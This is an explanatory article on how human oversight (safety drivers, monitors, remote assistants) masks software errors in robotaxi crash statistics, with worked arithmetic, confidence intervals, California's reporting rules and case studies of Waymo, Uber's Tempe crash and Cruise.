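# Comparing robotaxi crash rates with human drivers when people still oversee the cars

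## What a crash rate measures when people oversee the car

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for a fare while software drives. Waymo runs the largest fleet in the United States, and Tesla, Zoox and others run or test smaller ones. City officials deciding whether to welcome robotaxis, and passengers about to ride in one, usually want to know whether the car is safer than a human driver. The usual way to answer is to compare crash rates. The company counts how many of its vehicles had crashes of a given kind, divides by the miles the fleet drove, and compares the result with the human benchmark, which is the same rate for vehicles that people drive in the same places.

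Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. Even with such figures available, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question remains open.

Much of the dispute is about which human drivers, roads and crashes to use as the benchmark, but the fleet's own crash rate is also hard to interpret. People still help robotaxis from the driver's seat, the passenger seat or an office in another state, and a person who steps in at the right moment prevents a crash that would otherwise have been counted. The crash rate therefore measures the combined performance of the software and the people helping it.

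### Level 4 and the four jobs people do

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate the car. SAE International, a standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and robotaxi companies aim for Level 4. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions, such as one part of a city in fair weather, and needs no human as a fallback. If something fails or the car leaves those conditions, the system must bring the car to a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash, which the SAE standard calls a minimal risk condition. A Level 3 system may instead rely on a person who stands ready to take over, as Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*.

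The automation level describes what the system should be able to do, but it is a poor guide to how many people are helping it on a given day. Developers often supervise Level 4 cars during testing, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a crash study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Draft rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (2026) distinguish test cars by supervision, requiring a human test driver or remote operator to watch their driving continuously. Four human jobs matter when interpreting a crash count, and they differ in what the person can see and do, and how soon the person can act.

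A safety driver is a trained person in the driver's seat who can take over the controls at any moment. Of the four, a safety driver can intervene most fully, by braking, steering or accelerating, even when the software has not noticed its error. An alert driver needs about a second to see a problem and respond, and at 25 mph the car covers about 37 feet in that time. A second may be too long if the software swerves or brakes wrongly when something is close by. Alertness also fades when nothing happens for hours. Phil Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, identifies this complacency as a problem for people who supervise a car remotely, and it can affect safety drivers too.

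A safety monitor is an employee in the car, often in the passenger seat, who can stop it or call for help but may lack full controls. Electrek described the monitors in Tesla's Austin robotaxis as sitting with a finger on a kill switch. Such a monitor can stop the car from rolling into something ahead about as quickly as a safety driver could. But a monitor with only a stop button cannot steer around an obstacle or out of another vehicle's path, and stopping abruptly in traffic risks a rear-end collision.

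A remote assistant works elsewhere and answers the car's questions or suggests a path, while the software keeps driving. The SAE definition does not require this help to be in real time. Waymo has roughly 70 such agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is one agent for about 43 cars, so the agents cannot watch every car all the time. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* distinguishes a supervisor, who must notice trouble without being asked, from a decider, who responds when the car asks. A remote assistant in this arrangement is a decider, and can prevent an error only if the software detects that it may be about to make one. Koopman told AutoVision News, in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, that the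 danger is a car that fails to call for help when it should, because it is "driving confused without realizing it".

No remote assistant could have acted in the moments before a Waymo car struck a child near a school. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked but still hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The remote assistant, in Michigan, became involved after the crash, calling 911 and later directing the car to the curb.

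A remote driver, or teleoperator, steers, brakes and accelerates the car from elsewhere in real time. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, states that remote driving "is not driving automation". A remote driver can do much of what a safety driver can, but sees the road after a delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected answers from seven companies about their remote staff and found average one-way network delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. It also cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 25 mph a car moves 11 feet in that time, and the driver's command still has to travel back to the car. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, at which speed the car moves a little over 4 feet in 300 milliseconds.

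In practice, the line between assisting and driving is less clear than the definitions suggest. Bogdoll and colleagues noticed that classifying an object, a common example of remote assistance, is part of the driving task that the software is supposed to perform alone. The industry holds that the software stays in charge, so assistants carry no responsibility for safety. Koopman replies that the car would not have requested help if the answer made no difference to what it did next. He is right on that narrow point, and two Waymo incidents support him.

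A remote human's answer can put a car in danger as well as keep it out of danger. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that no crash followed. Two years earlier, by Koopman's account, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command, and a moped rider with a green light fell and slid. No injuries were reported.

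### How human help changes the count

These effects fit into one line of arithmetic. Let *e* be the rate of software errors that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. Let *c* be the share of those errors that people catch in time. Let *h* be the rate of crashes that the human intervention itself causes, and let *b* be the rate of crashes that neither the software nor anyone helping it could avert, such as being hit from behind while waiting at a light. Then

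observed rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + *h* + *b*

In a hypothetical example, the software makes 20 errors per million miles that would end in a crash. People catch 90% of them, their interventions cause 0.2 crashes, and 1 crash is unavoidable. The observed rate is 20 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 1, or 3.2 crashes per million miles. If human drivers in the same area crash 4 times per million miles, the company can truthfully report that its cars crash 20% less often than human drivers.

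If nobody oversees the cars and the software stays the same, no one is there to catch errors or cause new ones. Both *c* and *h* fall to zero, and the rate becomes 20 + 1, or 21, more than five times the human rate. When human help keeps software errors out of the crash count, the effect is called masking.

A different company could have the same crash rate of 3.2 without human help if its software made only 2.2 such errors per million miles. That software would be about nine times better on this measure.

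| Case | *e* | *c* | *h* | *b* | Observed rate | Against a human rate of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People catch 90% of errors | 20 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.2 | 20% lower |
| Same software, no one helping | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 21 | 5.25 times as high |
| Much better software, no one helping | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 20% lower |
| Errors halved, people catch 80% | 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.2 | 20% lower |

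The last row shows that the crash rate can stay flat while the software improves. This happens if a company halves its software errors but also cuts staff, so that they catch 80% of errors instead of 90%. The crash rate can also rise when the software hasn't changed. With the original software, the fleet loses its advantage over human drivers if the catch rate falls from 90% to 86%, which could happen because staff are tired or the network is slower.

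Crash reporting makes the masking worse because it includes supervisors' failed attempts to avoid a crash but not their successful ones. A federal order requires companies to report a crash if the automation was on within the 30 seconds before it. Teoh and colleagues therefore counted a crash as one with the automation in operation even when a human supervisor had grabbed the controls at the last moment to try to avoid it. If the supervisor succeeds, the company has no crash to report under that order.

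The formula simplifies by using a single *c*, although a safety driver will catch a slow drift toward a parked car far more often than a sudden swerve. It also assumes that the software would behave the same with nobody there, which is doubtful for remote assistance. A Level 4 car that requests help and gets no response might stay where it is, blocking the street and stranding its passenger but not crashing. If the company instead programmed the car to proceed on its best guess, some of those guesses would end in collisions, which belong in *e*. It would therefore be wrong to assume that answering a request for help always prevents a crash, or that it never does.

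Outsiders cannot currently get these numbers. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned declined to say how often their remote staff intervene. That frequency would help but would not be enough, because *c* depends on what would have happened each time if the person had not intervened.

### The safety of the service and the safety of the software

Masking does not make a crash rate false. Whether it misleads depends on what someone wants to learn from it.

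The observed crash rate is the right measure for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human-driven taxi, because the passenger cares about the service as the company runs it, including its human helpers. It does not matter to the passenger whether the software or a safety driver avoided the cyclist, just as airline passengers do not subtract the work of air traffic controllers when judging whether flying is safe. On the numbers above, the service at 3.2 is safer than human drivers at 4, and that result is valid even though people helped.

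The observed crash rate does not show how good the software is or what would happen with fewer helpers. A regulator deciding whether to let a company remove its safety drivers needs to know this. So does a city whose local fleet is about to grow tenfold while the number of remote assistants only doubles, or an investor whose forecast depends on one employee looking after a hundred cars. They need an estimate of *e*, or of how *c* will change, and the crash count provides neither.

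Confusion usually arises when someone measures a crash rate under one kind of oversight and quotes it for another. Miles with a safety driver show how the car performs with that person ready to take over. In driverless miles, which Waymo calls rider-only miles although many have no rider, nobody is at the wheel but remote assistance is still on call. These miles are much better evidence about the software than supervised miles, since nobody on board can intervene at the last second, but they don't show how much the remote staff contribute.

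### Miles, chance and small numbers

A crash count means little without exposure, the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. Exposure is normally measured as the fleet's mileage, which has to cover the same driving as the crash count. If a company combines miles driven with and without monitors, the resulting rate describes neither kind of driving. Outside researchers often lack the mileage. Teoh and colleagues found no national requirement to report it and restricted their comparison to Waymo, which publishes its own.

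A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the example of two human-driven cars that each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or 1 per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and collides with someone else's car also has a rate of 1 per 100 miles. Comparing that rate with 0.5 makes the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, even though its rate of crashed vehicles is the same as theirs. A fair comparison counts crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers, and rates are usually given as incidents per million miles.

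Companies and journalists often invert the crash rate and report miles per crash, which makes comparisons harder to judge. In an example that Waymo reprints, one fleet goes 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmark by 250,000 miles, but the first fleet's crash rate is 25% below its benchmark (1 crash per million miles against 1.33), while the second's is 50% below (2 against 4). Rates can also be added together, which is why the masking formula uses them. Miles-per-crash figures, such as 500,000 and 5 million, have to be converted into rates first.

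Crashes are rare and scattered, so even a fleet with a fixed underlying crash rate will, by chance, have more of them in some months than in others. Statisticians usually describe such counts with the Poisson distribution. If the true rate is λ per mile and the fleet drives *n* miles, the expected number of crashes is λ*n*, and the probability of seeing exactly *k* is exp(−λ*n*)(λ*n*)^*k* / *k*!. The observed count then gives an interval of plausible true rates. For the exact 95% interval, the lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time.

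The interval is very wide when there are few crashes. Four crashes in 1 million miles give an observed rate of 4 per million, and the exact interval runs from 1.1 to 10.2. A fleet with that record might be far better or far worse than human drivers.

More miles make the estimate of a fleet's crash rate more precise, but they don't separate the software's contribution from that of the people overseeing it. Suppose the fleet from the worked example, at 3.2 crashes per million miles, has driven 10 million miles and had 32 crashes. The interval is 2.2 to 4.5, which still includes the human rate of 4. After 100 million miles and 320 crashes, it is roughly 2.85 to 3.55, and the fleet is clearly below the human rate. That result could still come from either good software or mediocre software with attentive helpers.

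Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the robotaxi fleet, which has driven fewer miles than the human drivers in the benchmark. Waymo showed this by taking an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles and varying only the number of human miles in the benchmark. Adding human miles beyond about 100 million barely changed the interval.

If a fleet drives *n* miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on its true rate per mile, λ, is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The probability of zero events in *n* miles is exp(−λ*n*), and setting that equal to 5% gives λ*n* = 2.996. For example, 3 million miles without a serious injury is enough to rule out a rate above about 1 per million miles at 95% confidence, but not to show that the rate is zero.

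Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths. They let *R* be the probability of getting through one mile without a failure, so that *Rⁿ* is the probability of getting through *n* miles. To be confident to degree *C* that the car is at least that reliable, a tester needs

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

failure-free miles. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *R* is 1 − 0.0000000109. With *C* at 95%, the top of the fraction is −2.996 and the bottom is −0.0000000109, and the answer is about 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same result in one step, as 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

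That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the fleet's fatality rate were as low as the human one, estimating it to within 20% would require 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and ordinary crashes are so much more common that a few million miles without one can be enough, which is why robotaxi companies report on those outcomes first. Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles without a driver, but the company still publishes no separate comparison for deaths. It says it lacks the mileage for a statistically significant result in the areas where it drives.

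All these calculations assume that the system under test did the driving. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, developers almost always had trained operators behind the wheel, ready to take control. If a fleet drove 275 million miles without a death while its safety drivers caught 90% of the software's deadly errors, the 95% bound would apply to the software and safety drivers together. The software alone could make as many as 10.9 deadly errors per 100 million miles, ten times the human death rate.

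*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) makes the same point about the early Google cars. By April 2013 they had driven more than 435,000 miles with one crash, which Google said happened while a human was driving. Test drivers had closely supervised those miles, with orders to step in before anything hazardous happened. The paper also cites Bryant Walker Smith's estimate that a car would need to drive 725,000 miles without a crash or human assistance to show with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than a human driver. Google's cars had driven fewer miles than that, and had done so with human assistance. Kalra and Paddock mention that developers could recover some of the missing information by reviewing each takeover to work out whether the car would have crashed if the operator had left it alone.

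## Test cars with safety drivers: takeovers and simulated crashes

Most masking happens while a robotaxi is still being tested with a safety driver, but the car logs every takeover. California required companies to report these takeovers for more than a decade. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the safety drivers in its 2019 Phoenix test fleet had not taken over.

### California's disengagement reports

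A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, made by the safety driver or requested by the system. From 2014, every company with a permit to test automated cars on California's public roads had to file a yearly report of its disengagements and test miles. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) describes disengagements as events in which a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or some other concern. Companies did not have to report driving on private roads, in other states, in simulation or under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers.

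Companies and journalists divided the miles by the disengagements and treated the result as a score. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) noted that Waymo publicised its improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement. Claims Journal (2020) described California's figures as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, and reported one disengagement every 1,700 miles for Zoox and one every 118 miles for Apple.

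The 2025 figures illustrate the problem with scoring companies by miles per disengagement. Zoox's score was about three times Waymo's, but the gap may have little to do with how safely the two companies' software drives. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...*, from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, lists 20 disengagements for Zoox in 1,213,646 miles and 174 for Waymo in 3,346,709 miles. That is 60,682 miles per disengagement for Zoox (95% interval about 39,000 to 99,000) and 19,234 for Waymo (about 16,600 to 22,400), a difference that chance cannot explain.

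One reason is that nobody settled what counted as a disengagement. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old reporting requirement as covering any deactivation of automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones. Waymo's researchers understood the state's definition as covering only certain safety-relevant takeovers. Robohub called disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

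Waymo's figures suggest that disengagement rates depend heavily on the definition used. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) counts every switch out of automated mode in Phoenix as a disengagement. Fewer than 0.1% of these led to contact in simulation, and at least 27 did, so there were more than 27,000 in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 226 miles. The year before, Waymo had reported about one every 11,000 miles in California. The Phoenix rate is almost fifty times higher, probably mostly because Waymo counted disengagements differently, though driving conditions may also have contributed.

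Companies also choose where and what to test. One fleet can drive on wide suburban roads while another drives in central San Francisco, and a company can test an unreliable new version on a private track or in another state, where disengagements aren't counted. A company whose best software already carries paying passengers may have mainly new software, vehicles or areas left to test, so being further ahead can make its score look worse.

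A fleet's miles per disengagement can also improve because its safety drivers wait too long to take over. Suppose a fleet has 100 takeovers in a million miles, and five of them prevent a crash. The company then tells its drivers to wait until they are sure they need to act, and takeovers fall to 50 over the same distance. Miles per disengagement double from 10,000 to 20,000, even if a driver now reacts too late in one of the five dangerous moments and the car crashes. The DMV warned that its reports were not designed for comparing companies.

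### What California requires now

The DMV published draft rules for comment in April 2025 and revised them in December 2025 and January 2026. It adopted them on April 28, 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules allowing manufacturers to test and deploy heavy-duty autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Teamsters union sued over the provisions on heavy trucks, a case CBS News covered in *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

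California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* drops disengagement reports, which the DMV concluded had given no meaningful insight into safety. Instead, a company must report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, defined as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies report monthly, giving the time and place of each takeover and explaining the cause in plain language. This requirement begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on adoption.

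A company must report these takeovers even if its simulations predict that the car would not have crashed. But it does not have to report the simulation results, and the public will not learn which takeovers prevented a crash. Precautionary takeovers no longer count, which removes a lot of noise but also some evidence, because a driver who brakes early to be safe may have prevented a collision. The company is also the first to judge whether something malfunctioned. A dead sensor is clearly a malfunction. It is less clear whether working software that misjudges a cyclist's path counts as one, although the causes a company can select include the actions of other road users.

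The rules don't require companies to count remote interventions. If a driverless test car becomes immobilised, the company must report how long it was stuck, whether remote assistants tried to move it, and whether a remote driver or a remote assistant's command succeeded. If a remote assistant's answer kept a car moving or prevented a mistake, it doesn't appear in any of the monthly reports. Applicants for a driverless permit must describe what triggers a request for remote help, how fast staff respond and how long the network delays are. They can redact confidential business information from the public version.

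Two other new reports will help outsiders more. Companies must report their monthly test miles separately for cars with and without a test driver, so outsiders can match events to the right miles. They must also report hard braking by the software on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) at more than 5 metres per second squared. For each event, companies must name the object that triggered the braking or record that the system recognised none. These counts measure the software more directly, although they too will miss events where a safety driver brakes first.

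### Waymo's simulated crashes

Schwall and colleagues, all at Waymo, tried to identify the crashes that safety drivers had prevented. Their data cover 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers in the Phoenix area during 2019, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. The data also include 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. They counted every contact between a Waymo car and anything else, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a parked Waymo car.

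The researchers used counterfactual simulation, which means simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. They took the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover from its log, along with its sensor recordings. They loaded this data into the same version of the software that had been running in the car and let the software continue driving in simulation for a few seconds.

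They then compared the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else nearby. If the paths never overlapped, they recorded no contact. An overlap was only a possible collision, because the other people had reacted to the safety driver and might have reacted differently to the software. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who has no intention of crossing. The safety driver takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind has no reason to slow. In simulation, the Waymo car slows, and the vehicle behind, still following its recorded path, appears to drive through it.

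In such cases the researchers replaced the other person's recorded path with a modelled one. The modelled person responds to the Waymo car's simulated movement after a human response time, braking or swerving within the limits of what a person could do. Heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, among others, had separate models. If the simulation still ended in a collision, the researchers estimated its severity from the object struck, the speed and the angle.

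Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts, and simulations showed that another 27 takeovers would have ended in contact if the safety driver had not intervened, for a total of 47. In two of the real contacts, the safety driver had taken over shortly before, and the simulation showed a somewhat worse impact without the takeover. The researchers used the simulated severity for those two, so their paper lists 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

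An ordinary count would have included the 20 real contacts and missed the other 27, or 57% of the total. A figure of 62% (29 of 47) would be too high, because two of the 29 contacts really happened. The fleet's observed rate was about 3.3 contacts per million miles, and the estimated rate without safety drivers was about 7.7. If no takeover caused a contact, *c* in the masking formula was between 57% and 100%, depending on how many of the 20 real contacts a quicker or better driver could have prevented.

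| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Other vehicle reversing into the Waymo car | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stopped Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The safety drivers also changed the mix of crashes that actually happened. In all 14 of the real rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. They could do more about crossing and turning vehicles, and only one of the 15 angled contacts actually happened. The real contacts alone therefore understate the problem at intersections, which without safety drivers would have been almost as large as the rear-end problem and more dangerous.

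Eight of the 47 contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those eight were simulated. The worst was a simulated crash with a driver turning left across the Waymo car's path. In another, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign, and the simulated car braked from 44 to 31 mph before the impact. The researchers expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. By the rule of three, that puts the rate of such crashes below about 0.5 per million miles, a loose upper limit for events this serious.

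Schwall and colleagues stress that other road users broke a rule or made another error in nearly all 47 cases, including all eight of the most severe. This matters for deciding fault, but the safety drivers still avoided crashes that the software would not have. In four of the simulated crashes, the Waymo car was signalling and slowing for a right turn when another vehicle tried to pass on the right, and in simulation the Waymo car turned into that vehicle's path.

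Ordinary drivers would not necessarily have avoided the 27 crashes. Waymo chose safety drivers with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and monitored them for drowsiness. They did not have to steer or navigate, so they could give all their attention to possible hazards. The researchers expected them to avoid collisions better than a person driving normally.

The paper gives no ratio of Waymo's crash rate to that of human drivers. Its count includes contacts at less than 2 mph, while about 60% of human crashes that only damage property are not reported to the police, according to a 2010 federal estimate. Schwall and colleagues wrote that their rates compared favourably with those from studies that record ordinary drivers in detail, but they published no figures to show this and instead compared the mix of crash types. Waymo's cars never left the road, hit a fixed object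 or rolled over, in reality or in simulation. Such crashes account for 27% of fatal collisions on similar urban roads in the United States.

### How far to trust the simulation

The hardest part is predicting what other people would have done. Waymo's models gave one response to each situation, although real drivers differ in how quickly they react and whether they are looking at the road. Reacting half a second later can determine whether two cars touch. In the simulated head-on crash, the Waymo car stopped in its lane and a wrong-way driver hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed this driver was too impaired or tired to react, which is plausible but impossible to check.

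Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated crashes might not have happened, and that some takeovers that looked harmless in simulation might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted. Removing every simulated crash would lower the total by 27, but missed crashes could raise it by much more, because more than 27,000 takeovers showed no contact. If the simulation was wrong about one in a thousand of those, it missed about 27 crashes, as many as it found. Most of those takeovers were probably routine and carried no risk, but even rare mistakes could change the total considerably.

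The order of the steps may also lower the count. The researchers used the models of human behaviour only when the first simulation showed an overlap, so the models could remove a possible collision but not add one. Another driver might have swerved into the Waymo car had the software stayed in control, but that collision would not be counted if the recorded path was clear. The paper suggests it would be better to run each takeover with a range of human responses and report a probability of contact.

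Outsiders cannot check any of this because Waymo ran the simulations with proprietary behaviour models. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) explain in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that the company uses closed-course tests to confirm that its simulated car performs like the real one, for example when braking hard. Those tests do not cover how other people react. Waymo published descriptions of the contacts and diagrams of the most serious ones, and invited other researchers to review them. To test the 27, and especially the thousands of takeovers that Waymo judged harmless, a reviewer would need the logs and permission to rerun them with slower or less attentive drivers.

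Driverless miles could in principle check the simulation, because no safety driver is there to prevent a crash. At 7.7 contacts per million miles, the 65,000 driverless miles should have produced 0.5 contacts. They produced one, when another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind and the other vehicle's airbags went off. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.4 to 86 per million miles, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the simulation. Waymo had also extended the period to September 2020 to include that crash, which was candid but makes the driverless rate look worse than a period chosen in advance would have.

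The result applies to Waymo's 2019 software, in one part of Arizona, on one type of minivan. The researchers replayed each takeover with the old software because Waymo had used the 2019 takeovers to improve later versions, so they would not have been a fair test of a new version. As a result, the estimate became out of date as soon as Waymo changed the software.

Schwall and colleagues called their paper the first to report every real and simulated contact over millions of miles, and no robotaxi company appears to publish a current equivalent. Waymo's main safety figures now cover driverless miles, which have no safety-driver takeovers to simulate. Companies still testing with safety drivers could produce such counts from their own logs, but California's new rules do not require them to.

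### The Uber crash in Tempe

Safety drivers don't always catch the software's errors. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software and the safety driver did in the last seconds before the crash.

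The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly treated her as standing still or moving along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

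With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that the pedestrian was in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her. It then took no action for one second. Uber had built in this pause because the software raised false alarms. The company relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies, but the car did not warn the driver when the pause began. After the pause, the software could not avoid the collision within the braking limit Uber had set, and in that situation it was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

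The safety driver's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash.

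Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. With Volvo's system off and its own emergency braking restricted, Uber relied mainly on the safety driver to prevent a collision.

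Uber's crash record had given little warning. Its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. In one of the other four, a safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks while the software was driving. The drivers may well have been making up for the software's weakness with these pedestrians all along, which the crash count would not show.

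Disengagement figures might not have given a warning either, because a driver who is watching television rarely takes over. The car's software also reported no sensor or system failure on the fatal trip. If the same thing had happened under California's new rules, but the driver had looked up and braked in time, a company could have argued that nothing had malfunctioned and that it had no takeover to report.

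The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It cited experiments and accident studies from air traffic control, aviation, shipping and industrial monitoring, which found that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and are more likely to miss one when failures are rare. In the masking formula, *c* therefore tends to fall as *e* falls, which can offset some of the gain from better software.

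In Phoenix, Waymo's safety drivers prevented only 27 simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles, or one every 226,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is one in about 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time driving for one person. The drivers took over far more often for other reasons, which may have helped keep them alert, but those takeovers should also become rarer as the software improves.

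How well a company supervises its safety drivers therefore affects its crash rate. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per car to one, and it rarely reviewed its cabin camera video. Even so, it had caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerted the driver and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds.

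## Cruise in San Francisco: remote help and a withheld account

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors bought in 2016, began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. The cars had no safety driver on board, and staff oversaw them from a remote operations centre. Cruise published a crash comparison for its driverless miles but did not include how often the remote staff had helped.

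### The first million driverless miles

Cruise reported that its cars had driven a million driverless miles by February 2023, nearly all of them in San Francisco. It claimed that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than people driving in similar conditions, 92% fewer collisions in which the Cruise car was the primary contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute led the study behind the human benchmark. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national crash data cover only crashes reported to the police and national mileage data lack detail on where people drove. Her team therefore used recordings from ride-hail cars. These covered 5.6 million miles in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018 but left out some of the city's faster roads.

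The university recorded a large fleet, which supplied most of the data, and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute recorded a smaller one with more precise instruments. Some cars were in both fleets, so the researchers could see which crashes each set of instruments had missed. A statistical model used this overlap to estimate the true rate at one crash every 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million miles. According to Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, Cruise developed the model itself.

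Cruise based its first percentages on an early, rougher version of the benchmark. Its *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) revised them using the finished version. Multiplying the revised percentages by the benchmark gives the approximate number of collisions Cruise must have counted in its million miles.

| Kind of collision | Human benchmark per million miles | Cruise's estimate for its cars | Implied number of Cruise collisions |
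|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.9 | 65% fewer | 23 |
| As the primary contributor | 32.45 | 94% fewer | 2 |
| With a meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | 74% fewer | 3 |

Cruise had listed 36 collisions, so it apparently left out about 13 as too slight to appear in the human data. That is reasonable in principle, because its cars' sensors could detect the tap of a hand. Even with all 36 included, the rate would be about 45% below the human benchmark of 64.9 per million miles, which is outside the 95% interval of 25 to 50.

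The other two comparisons are weaker. Cruise investigated each of its own collisions to decide who had contributed most, but assumed that the human drivers were the primary contributor in half of theirs. For injury risk, the human benchmark treated every crash with a pedestrian or cyclist as serious. Cruise's cars had five contacts with pedestrians or cyclists, all while the car was stationary and none with a reported injury. Cruise's percentage implies only three risky collisions in total, so the company must have excluded at least two of the five.

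The human drivers may also have faced different conditions. Safe Autonomy (2023), a blog on automated vehicle safety, noted that almost a third of them were under 30 and that they drove leased cars. It found no adjustment for weather, congestion or time of day. In a permit filing, Cruise (2022) reported more than 600,000 driverless miles by December 2022. Its newly expanded service across most of the city ran only from 9 p.m. to 5:30 a.m., so time of day could matter a lot. Streets are emptier at night, but a larger share of drivers are drunk or tired.

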